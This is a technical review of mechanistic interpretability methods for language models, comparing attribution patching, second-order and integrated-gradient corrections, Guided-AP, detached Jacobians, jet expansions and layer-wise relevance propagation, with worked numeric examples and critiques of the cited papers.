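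Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, looking for estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged about 40% of the components and caught 89% of the large errors (recall). Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large (precision), compared with about 16% of all components. The score worked much better when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects. For such components, a tiny estimate in the denominator can produce a high score even when the absolute error is negligible.

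Computing the score takes as much work as applying the second-order correction, because the score contains the quadratic term. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads captured 97% of the improvement on GPT-2 IOI with 28% of the computation. The 28% can't include scoring, which requires the quadratic term for every head. The score is more useful for choosing which components to actually patch.

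A high score can also correctly flag a bad gradient estimate that the quadratic correction would make worse. For the saturated GELU neuron whose pre-activation moves from −3 to 2, the score is 6.5, but the quadratic term has the wrong sign, so adding it increases the error.

A gradient estimate is more likely to be wrong when a neuron or attention weight is saturated, when the patch is about as large as the activation it replaces, or when the patched component is a whole layer or residual stream vector. Checking for these warning signs doesn't require computing second derivatives.

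### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average over the whole patch:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

This equation is exact, but in practice one averages the gradient over S points between the two activations, which introduces a small error. The average corrects saturation and overshoot, including the overshoot that Syed and colleagues saw.

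Even a single gradient can give a much better estimate if it is taken at a well-chosen point. For a step of +1 in the two-neuron example, the true change is 1.954. The gradient at the start predicts 1.583, while the gradient at the midpoint predicts 1.995. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives 1.876, with about twice the midpoint's error and the opposite sign. This matches a general result in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) for sets that contain each patch in both directions. The paper also found that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching a whole activation vector in a language model.

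The method takes a lot of computation if each component needs its own path. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head directly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt, less than a tenth as many, and would give exact answers. Per-component integrated gradients is therefore useful for checking a theory of the errors but not for saving computation.

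*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this extra computation by moving the whole input from one prompt to the other in m steps and computing gradients for all edges at each step. This takes m times as much computation as attribution patching, however many edges there are. It also works for metrics whose gradient is zero at the start, such as the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because the gradient becomes nonzero further along the path. But every component changes at the same time, so an edge's score includes its interactions with other edges and no longer estimates the effect of changing that edge alone.

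Researchers have also used integrated gradients for SAE latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that attribution patching generally estimated latents' effects well but sometimes underestimated them, and that integrated gradients gave significantly better estimates. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) computes integrated gradients in ten steps from zero to the latents' actual values. Its printed formula adds 11 gradients but divides by 10, so code that follows it literally would overstate even a linear effect by 10%.

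### Adding the second-order term

The second-order correction adds the quadratic term from Taylor's theorem to the estimate:

corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the two-neuron example, this moves the predicted output for a step of −1 from −0.742 to −0.222. The true output is −0.159, so the error falls from 0.583 to 0.063.

The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. The calculation first backpropagates the metric to get its gradient g and keeps the record of that computation. It then differentiates the single number g · δ with respect to the activation to get Hδ. Finally, it takes the dot product of Hδ with δ. Zhang and Wang measured the total time at about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

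The remaining error can be as large as L₃‖δ‖³/6, so a large patch may need several steps. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each. With a_k = a + kδ/K, it computes

corrected effect = Σ [∇M(a_k) · δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ / (2K²)], for k = 0 to K − 1

Each part has an error of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6. Adding the K errors gives a bound of L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter. In the example, the predicted output with two steps is −0.166. Its error is 0.008, which is an eighth of the one-step error and better than the bound guarantees.

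These products are cheap only if one of them serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe computing a single product for all components together and reading off each one's share. For component i, that share is

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other components j

Only the term with Hᵢᵢ applies when component i is patched alone. The rest describes how its effect would change if the other components were patched too, and it can be much larger. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared each attention head's own curvature with its combined interactions on the IOI task in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, the interactions were 77 times as large for the median head.

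The correct term for a single patch therefore needs a separate product for each component. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per product and 0.009 seconds per real patch run in batches of 16, so one product took about as long as measuring 15 patches exactly.

### How well the second-order correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, the top-5 error, is the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects over all heads. In the factual tasks, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement, and the corrupted prompt has one token replaced at random. Dashes mark settings where integrated gradients required too much computation.

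| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
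| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI in GPT-2 Small and Llama, five steps removed more than 80% of the error. In GPT-2 Small, even one step moved the misranked head up to 12th place. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the quadratic term overshot, and five steps brought the error only slightly below its original level. Users of the correction should therefore compare one step with at least three, because the single step is unreliable if the two disagree.

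The factual results are harder to explain by curvature. Integrated gradients along one component's path approaches the true effect as the number of points grows, so Zhang and Wang treat it as the limit of achievable accuracy. Yet on the three factual tasks where they ran it, ten points left errors of 32% to 64%, within half a percentage point of the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M IOI, going from 10 to 35 points raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with real patching, both have probably converged to something other than the effect that patching measures. This could happen if the gradient and the patch covered different token positions. The factual results are therefore weak evidence that linearization itself fails on factual recall. When extra steps stop helping, the next check is whether the estimate and the real patch change exactly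 the same activations.

### Before and after the neuron's nonlinearity

For single neurons, Zhang and Wang found that one correction step reduced the error by 56% to 67% for patches made before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for patches made after it. In Pythia-410M, the median error fell from 35.2% to 11.7% for patches before the function and from 4.3% to 4.0% for patches after it.

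The large improvement before the function is further evidence that most of the error there comes from the neuron's own curvature, contrary to Zhang and Wang's general claim. They attribute the small gain after the function to the rest of the network responding almost linearly, which amounts to the same conclusion for single neurons. For attention heads, where the error does come from later layers, one step reduced the median error by 72% to 90%.

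For single neurons, correcting the estimate before the function is therefore not worth the extra computation, because the uncorrected gradient after the function is more accurate.

### GIM and effects of joint changes

Some methods modify the gradient to estimate something other than the effect of a single patch. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduced gradient interaction modifications (GIM) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* to estimate the combined effect of changing several components. Suppose an attention head puts half its weight on each of two tokens that carry the same information. Removing one attention score doesn't change the output, because the other token takes over its weight, but removing both does. The correct estimate for removing either score alone is therefore zero, but GIM is designed to give each a nonzero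 estimate.

It makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even.
- It freezes the normalization factor.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including the gate and up readings of a gated MLP.

Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an input x = 3 that enters a product as 4x and 5x. The product is 180, but its gradient times x is 360. Halving gives the right answer when x is patched to zero, but the wrong one for a small patch. If x falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the halved one predicts 6. They acknowledge a related problem, that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

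GIM does well at finding circuits, sets of components that reproduce a behavior when the rest are patched out together. One score in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, measures how much of the behavior a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1 if the circuit shows the behavior more strongly than the full model. In tests by Edin and colleagues, GIM averaged 2.13 on this score, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients on the inputs and 0.93 for attribution patching. On a second MIB score, which ignores the sign of each component's effect when selecting the circuit, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

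GIM usually made estimates of single-head effects worse. Zhang and Wang found that its top-5 error was higher than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 tasks, including a rise from 18.1% to 54.7% on GPT-2 IOI. They also found, in another test on Pythia-410M, that GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM can therefore improve the typical estimate while distorting the largest ones.

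The multi-step correction is far more accurate than GIM for single heads, but GIM's circuit score is higher in five of the six *MIB* settings that both papers report, and equal in the sixth. A more accurate estimate of each component's own effect therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better circuit.

### Guided-AP: correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the others. It relies on the observation that errors on one prompt often lean in the same direction. For one prompt and one MLP layer, it works as follows:

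1. Estimate the effects of all neurons by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that has not been patched.

Using the median prevents a few very wrong estimates from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are −0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, their median is 0.02 and their mean is 0.112. Adding the median to an unmeasured neuron's estimate of 0.10 gives 0.12, while adding the mean would give 0.21.

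Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with 14,336 neurons, using 100 groups of prompts per task. They compared it with using the same computing time to actually patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

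The correction needs the median error from a random sample of neurons. Using the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings, nearly doubling it on IOI in Gemma. These neurons have different errors from the thousands of others.

A smaller test on 30 groups of IOI prompts compared several corrections. The error here is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true effects. Except in the first and last rows, each method measures or corrects only a few hundred neurons individually.

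| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Real patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One Hessian-vector product per selected neuron | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. It was no more accurate than patching the neurons with the largest estimates, because both methods leave most neurons' estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP does better because a single shift improves the estimates for all neurons.

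The gain is small in absolute terms because the uncorrected error was already below 2%. Both Guided-AP and patching the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction helps more with adding up many small effects than with finding the largest ones. Effects this small are also sensitive to rounding. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against true effects, using 64-bit arithmetic for the final calculation of those effects, the error reduction on IOI in Gemma fell from 17% to 10%. Using 64-bit values for the measurements as well raised it to 16%.

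A second version learns each component's average error from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual completion, with attention heads in two Qwen models, it reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% without any patching on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helped, they project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it required.

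### Verifying the components that matter

The final check is to actually patch the components, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects. Because this order can miss components whose effects the gradient underestimates, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the unchecked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the search could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so strong interactions can make the limit unreliable.

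It is also worth running a small random sample of real patches at the start of a study. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, and a researcher could not have predicted the second result from the first. The 64 random patches in Guided-AP can also serve this purpose, since researchers can use them to check whether the estimates follow the true effects before relying on them.

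Beyond a certain point, using more prompts helps more than improving the gradient estimates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that component scores in GPT-2 Small vary from prompt to prompt even with exact patching. Because of this variation, averaging over a limited set of prompts and keeping only the top components can produce different circuits, and correcting the gradient does not fix this.

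### Which method to use

Zhang and Wang recommend a single Hessian-vector product for models with 8 billion parameters or more, because integrated gradients takes too much compute at that size. Their advice is about which correction to use, not whether to use real patching instead. They needed the true effects of Llama 3.1 8B's heads to measure top-5 error, so real patching was clearly feasible for a model of that size. The table below therefore lists real patching as the recommended method wherever the number of components allows it.

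| Situation | Method | Extra cost beyond attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Single MLP neurons | Use the gradient after the activation function | None |
| Attention queries and keys | Recompute the attention weights exactly, as in AtP* | Less than two forward passes in total |
| Whole layers, or heads in a moderate number of prompts | Patch all of them | One forward pass per component |
| Thousands of small components on one prompt | Guided-AP | A few hundred forward passes per layer |
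| Average effects over thousands of prompts for one task | Learned average errors, tested on held-out prompts first | Real patches on the earlier prompts |
| Metric with zero gradient at the starting point | Integrated gradients, moving the whole input | One forward and backward pass per step |
| Circuit whose components will be kept or removed together | GIM | No extra passes |
| Finding out whether curvature caused an error | Reliability score and multi-step correction | More than a real patch for each component |
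| Claim about a particular component | Real patching on several prompts | One forward pass per prompt |

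## Rebuilding a forward pass exactly by freezing its gates

Attribution patching estimates how an output would change if an activation changed. A Jacobian computed with the nonlinear factors frozen can instead divide the output the model actually produced among the prompt's tokens, with shares that sum to that output. The ordinary Jacobian of a transformer can't do this. Golden (2025) computed the frozen version, called the detached Jacobian, for whole language models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (an earlier version was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*).

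### Bias-free image denoisers

The method comes from image processing. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and in general f(αx) = α f(x) for any α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives

J(x) x = f(x)

The ordinary Jacobian times the input therefore equals the output. A bias breaks this equality. For example, ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 is 2, but the slope times the input is 1 × 3 = 3, because the product leaves out the −1.

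Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that remove noise from photographs. They wrote the output of an ordinary ReLU network as A x + b, where A is the Jacobian at the noisy image x and b is the net bias, the combined effect of all the network's additive constants. The net bias was small at the noise levels used in training but grew sharply at higher levels, where the networks also performed badly. Networks without these constants did much better at the higher levels. One trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) matched the best methods on noise with a standard deviation of 90.

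Without a net bias, the Jacobian describes everything the network does to one image. Each row contains the weights that combine the input pixels into one output pixel. These weights showed that the network averages over uniform areas but not across edges. Most singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most directions in the input, and more of them as the noise increases.

Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) traces the exact reconstruction to an earlier paper on the "extended data Jacobian matrix". Since that earlier paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence driven mask design for self-supervised seismic denoising* (2023) has applied it to seismic recordings, and *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) has applied it to networks that both denoise and classify images.

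In all these networks, the matrix that rebuilds the output is also the true derivative, so it exactly predicts the response to a small change in the input as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Arcadia Science used both properties on simulated genetic data, where averaging the Jacobian over many inputs recovered the known effect of each gene variant. In a transformer, one matrix rebuilds the output and a different one predicts the response to small changes.

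### Freezing a transformer

Removing biases isn't enough to make every transformer layer's output scale in proportion to its input. Doubling the input to RMSNorm leaves its output unchanged, and doubling the input to a gated neuron with an open gate roughly quadruples its output. Golden therefore freezes one factor in each type of layer. In the formulas below, a star marks a value recorded in the forward pass.

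- Normalization: γ ⊙ x / r*
- Attention at position i: the sum over j of A*_ij W_O W_V x_j
- Gated MLP: W_out (φ(W_gate x)* ⊙ W_up x)

Each layer now multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and adding its output to the residual stream is linear too. Multiplying out all the layers and collecting the terms for each token gives

y = J⁺_1 x_1 + J⁺_2 x_2 + … + J⁺_k x_k

Here y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, x_i is the embedding of token i, and J⁺_i is that token's detached Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, each J⁺_i is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The researcher applies PyTorch's detach function to the starred factors, so automatic differentiation treats them as constants and returns J⁺ instead of the ordinary Jacobian. This leaves the forward pass unchanged.

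Although J⁺_i multiplies only one embedding, its entries depend on the whole prompt because every token can influence the frozen gates and attention weights. For example, if the word "not" closes a gate that would have let through information from another word, this effect appears in the other word's matrix rather than in the matrix for "not".

If a model has biases, the frozen network computes the same sum plus a constant vector, which is the sum of the biases after each has passed through the later frozen layers. Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 have no biases in their linear layers, so their shares add up without this vector.

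*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map for models with plain MLPs by freezing the ratio φ(z)/z for each neuron, which for GELU is Φ(z). In the two-neuron example from earlier sections, the map is 0.841 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.341, −0.5). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives 0.841, the true output, while the ordinary Jacobian gave 1.083.

Their full map has a matrix for every pair of input and output positions. For a 1,000-token prompt in a 4,096-dimensional model, that would be about 17 trillion numbers, so Atad and colleagues reduce each matrix to a single number, such as the input token's contribution to one logit.

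### One neuron with several exact explanations

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has two inputs, with x₁ = 1 as the gate's pre-activation and x₂ = 2 as the other linear reading. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the neuron's output is 1 × 0.731 × 2 = 1.462.

The ordinary gradient is (1.855, 0.731), and multiplying it by the input gives 3.317, more than twice the output. With the gate frozen at 0.731, the map is (0, 0.731), which gives the exact output, 1.462, and attributes all of it to x₂.

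We could also freeze x₂ and the sigmoid and keep the remaining factor x₁ as the variable. The map is then (1.462, 0), which is just as exact but assigns the whole output to x₁. A third option is to freeze only the sigmoid and give each input half the credit for the product. Some relevance rules for gated layers split products this way.

An exact map doesn't even require information about how the neuron works. For any function f and nonzero input x, the matrix f(x) xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to f(x). Here that matrix is 1.462/5 × (1, 2) = (0.292, 0.585). The table compares all these maps with the real neuron.

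| Map | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total | Change if x₁ rises by 0.1 | Change if x₂ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 | 0.186 | 0.073 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0 | 0.073 |
| x₂ and sigmoid frozen | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 | 0.146 | 0 |
| Sigmoid frozen, credit halved | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| f(x) xᵀ/‖x‖² | 0.292 | 1.170 | 1.462 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
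| Real neuron | – | – | 1.462 | 0.188 | 0.073 |

We therefore can't use exactness to decide which explanation is right. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1.462 to zero. These two effects add up to 2.924, so no shares that sum to 1.462 can match both.

The same problem appears in control theory, where engineers write a nonlinear system as f(x) = A(x) x to use methods for linear systems. *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2025) notes that A(x) is not unique when x has more than one dimension. Adding any matrix that sends x to zero to A(x) leaves the product unchanged. According to *Optimal Regulation of Nonlinear Input-Affine Systems* (2025), the controller's performance depends on which A(x) the engineer chooses.

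The other limitation is that the map with the gate frozen is exact only at the input itself and doesn't give the model's response to nearby changes, although Atad and colleagues call their map a local approximation of the transformer. In the last two columns of the table, the frozen map predicts no response to x₁, while the ordinary gradient predicts both small changes well, even though its total is wrong.

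Golden notes that the matrices differ greatly a short distance from the original input, but considers this less important for language models because real inputs are separate token embeddings with nothing meaningful between them. The frozen map still can't predict the effect of replacing one token with another, which is a meaningful change, so each new prompt requires another forward pass.

### Reconstruction results in language models

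Golden's reconstructions had a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models with up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The method also worked on versions of Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 and on a Qwen 3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B took about 10 seconds.

These errors are at the level of rounding, which confirms that the code froze every nonlinear factor. They don't show that the map is a good explanation, because any correct implementation produces them. The same applies to other frozen models. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies an image generator, replaces each MLP with a transcoder and adds back the transcoder's recorded error. The replacement matches the original MLP on the recorded input by definition, however badly the transcoder approximates it.

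Golden measured the matrices' stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, the first token is always a start-of-text marker, so these two averages may not be typical of ordinary words.

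Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole forward computation. A low stable rank doesn't establish this, because stable rank doesn't depend on the direction of the embedding. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, for a stable rank of 1.01. If an embedding of length 1 has components of 0.1 and 0.995 along the corresponding input directions, the two parts of the output have lengths 1 and 0.995. Dropping the second part would lose about half of the output's squared length. A direct test would keep only the largest singular values and measure how much of the output they reproduce.

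The low rank also depends on what one freezes. A matrix that maps x exactly to f(x) can have rank 1, such as f(x) xᵀ/‖x‖², or a much higher rank if we add a matrix that maps x to zero. Low rank is therefore a property of the map Golden chose and may not hold for other exact maps of the same computation.

### Reading the singular vectors and steering with the map

Golden translated the singular vectors into tokens by comparing the input directions with the embeddings and passing the output directions through the unembedding. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions gave "most" and "first", and the input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is" along with some unrelated tokens.

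For the same prompt, the matrices for early layers of Qwen 3 14B gave unintelligible tokens. From about layer 25 they gave words for bridges, roads and exits, and the predicted word "only" became prominent later. Golden describes some place names in the last layers as locations with notable bridges, but this interpretation is loose because the lists include Kuwait, Edmonton and Saskatchewan.

These readable tokens may not reveal much beyond the output. If a matrix is nearly rank 1, its product with almost any embedding points along its first output direction. Decoding that direction is then almost the same as decoding the token's contribution to the layer's output. Showing that the singular vectors add something would require comparing their decoded tokens with those decoded directly from the residual stream.

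Golden also used a detached Jacobian from one phrase to steer the model on another. The steering phrase was "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". At an intermediate layer L, Golden replaced the activation f_L(x_new) for a new prompt with

λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺_L(x_steer) x_new

Here λ sets how much of the original activation remains. With this change, Qwen 3 8B continued the prompt "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about a trip to New York, wrote about a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

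Golden argues that this success shows the matrix captures real semantic representations. But the experiment has only three examples, and it applies the matrix to embeddings other than those it was computed for. If the matrix is nearly rank 1, it turns most embeddings into multiples of one vector, and adding that vector alone might have the same effect. The experiment would need ordinary steering vectors of the same length as a control.

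### Choosing between exact decompositions

Several decompositions can be exact, so they have to be compared by how well they predict the effect of changing the prompt. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes attention weights and normalization, as Golden does, but divides each neuron's activation differently. It computes how much each part of the input contributes to the neuron's pre-activation, then uses a softmax to turn these contributions into positive shares of the activation.

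The ReLU neuron from the first section receives +3 from one attention head and −2 from another, and outputs 1. The table compares the two methods' results for this neuron with the effect of removing each head.

| | Head contributing +3 | Head contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Softmax shares | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Drop in output if removed | 1 | −2 | – |

Freezing the gate gives the right effect for the second head but three times the right effect for the first. The softmax shares are nearly right for the first head but give the second a small positive share, even though it suppresses the neuron.

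Hong and colleagues tested their shares by removing tokens. In Llama 2 13B, removing the tokens their method scored highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than removing those scored highest by several gradient and attention methods. When they kept only each method's highest-scoring tokens, all the methods performed about equally well.

Another DePass experiment added false statements to questions, then removed the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthful text. On one set of questions, the false statements lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 57.5% to 10.2%. Removing the tokens DePass selected raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. These experiments support DePass for finding influential tokens, but they don't show that its softmax rule is better than freezing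 the gate.

### Jet expansions and their remainder

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, divide a model's computation into paths without requiring the paths to add up to the output. A jet is a Taylor polynomial treated as a function of the input. The zeroth-order jet is a constant and the first-order jet is the tangent. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream into parts, such as the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers.
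2. Compute a jet of the next layer at each part, as if that part were the whole input.
3. Evaluate every jet at the full stream and take a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Subtract this average from the layer's true output and keep the difference as an explicit remainder.

The ReLU neuron with parts 3 and −2 has a full input of 1. The tangent at 3 predicts an output of 1, and the tangent at −2 predicts 0. Weighting them equally gives 0.5 and leaves a remainder of 0.5. Putting all the weight on the first part gives another exact decomposition, with shares of 1 and 0.

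Chen and colleagues prove that residual networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs have exact first-order expansions. The weights that make the expansion exact depend on the input, so they serve much the same purpose as frozen gates. For other networks, increasing the order of the jets doesn't necessarily shrink the remainder, because a single part of the residual stream can be far from the full stream.

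In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's was usually between 0.85 and 1, averaged over 100 sentences. Chen and colleagues treat a high cosine as a sign of a small remainder, but the remainder can still be large enough to change the predicted token. For example, the logits (10, 11) and (11, 10) predict different tokens even though their cosine similarity is 0.995. It would be better to compare the remainder's length with the differences between the leading logits.

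Some uses deliberately leave a large remainder. Chen and colleagues extracted paths that depend only on the current token and used them to score every possible pair of consecutive tokens, without running the model on any text. In Llama 2 7B, safety training reduced the score on a toxicity benchmark from 21.25 to 0, but the total weight of toxic token pairs fell only from 0.0345 to 0.0338. They conclude that the training hid toxic knowledge without erasing it.

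We can't establish this from the token pairs alone, because whatever made the model safer must be mainly in the remainder. Running the model gives better evidence. On the most difficult prompts, its toxicity score fell only from 88% to 84%.

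## Passing relevance through nonlinear layers with conservation rules

An exact decomposition of an output depends on which factors one freezes, so any method that divides an output among its inputs has to choose which ones to freeze. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, makes this choice with a separate rule for each type of layer. LRP starts with an output score, such as the logit of the predicted token or the difference between two logits, and treats it as the relevance of the output. Each layer then divides the relevance of its outputs among its inputs, until every input token has a share.

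The rules are meant to keep total relevance constant across layers, a property called conservation. If the score is 5, the relevances in each layer should add up to 5. Neurons inside the model also receive relevance, so one backward pass ranks them along with the tokens.

### Linear layers, biases and the stabilizer

A linear layer computes outputs z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j. Each input's relevance is proportional to what it contributed:

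R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij R_j / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))

The small constant ε, called the stabilizer, prevents division by zero. The ReLU neuron from earlier sections receives +3 from one attention head and −2 from another, and outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, the heads get relevances of 3 and −2.

Suppose the neuron also has a bias of −0.5. Its output and relevance fall to 0.5, but the heads still get 3 and −2, which add up to 1, twice the neuron's relevance. The bias gets the remaining −0.5. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) treat this share as preserved, because a bias is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. They note two alternatives, which are to divide the share equally among the real inputs or to leave the bias out.

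The stabilizer also absorbs some relevance, usually very little, but this matters when large contributions nearly cancel. In the two-neuron example, the input (1, 1) gives the second neuron a pre-activation of 1 − 1 = 0. Its activation and relevance are therefore zero, so the rule with a stabilizer passes nothing back through it, and the inputs get 0.841 and 0. Freezing the GELU gates without a stabilizer gives 1.341 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to the output, but only the second gives the second input a negative share, as it should, since setting that input to zero would raise the output by 0.841.

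Image researchers often use variants of the basic rule that give more weight to positive contributions, because ordinary relevance maps of image models are noisy. Achtibat and colleagues saw no such noise in language models and kept the basic rule for them.

### Activation functions, gated products and normalization

An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule assigns all of the output's relevance to the input. The rule ignores the slope of the function, so a saturated neuron with a large activation can pass back a large relevance even if a small change in its input would not change its output.

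A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. The half rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance. In the SwiGLU neuron from the previous section, with an output of 1.462, the activated gate and the other factor each get 0.731. The identity rule then passes the gate's share back through the Swish function to x₁. An older rule gives all the relevance to the other factor and none to the gate. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule "signal-take-all". On this neuron, the rule reproduces Golden's frozen map.

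Multiplying the gradient by the input badly violates conservation in normalization layers. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance gets through a LayerNorm, where ε here is the small constant inside the normalization. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, that is about 0.001%. The same effect made J x nearly zero in the section on computing Jacobians. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the scaling factor as a constant, which makes the layer linear, and apply the linear rule.

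### Attention with frozen or differentiated weights

Attention multiplies value vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. Ali and colleagues freeze the weights, so the values get all the relevance and the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model computes the weights, get none. Achtibat and colleagues object that this ignores how the model chose where to attend. Their method, AttnLRP, splits each product of a weight and a value equally between the two. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax with the rule

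R_i = s_i (R′_i − a_i Σ_j R′_j)

where s_i is an attention score, a_i is the resulting weight and R′_i is that weight's relevance. Finally, it splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

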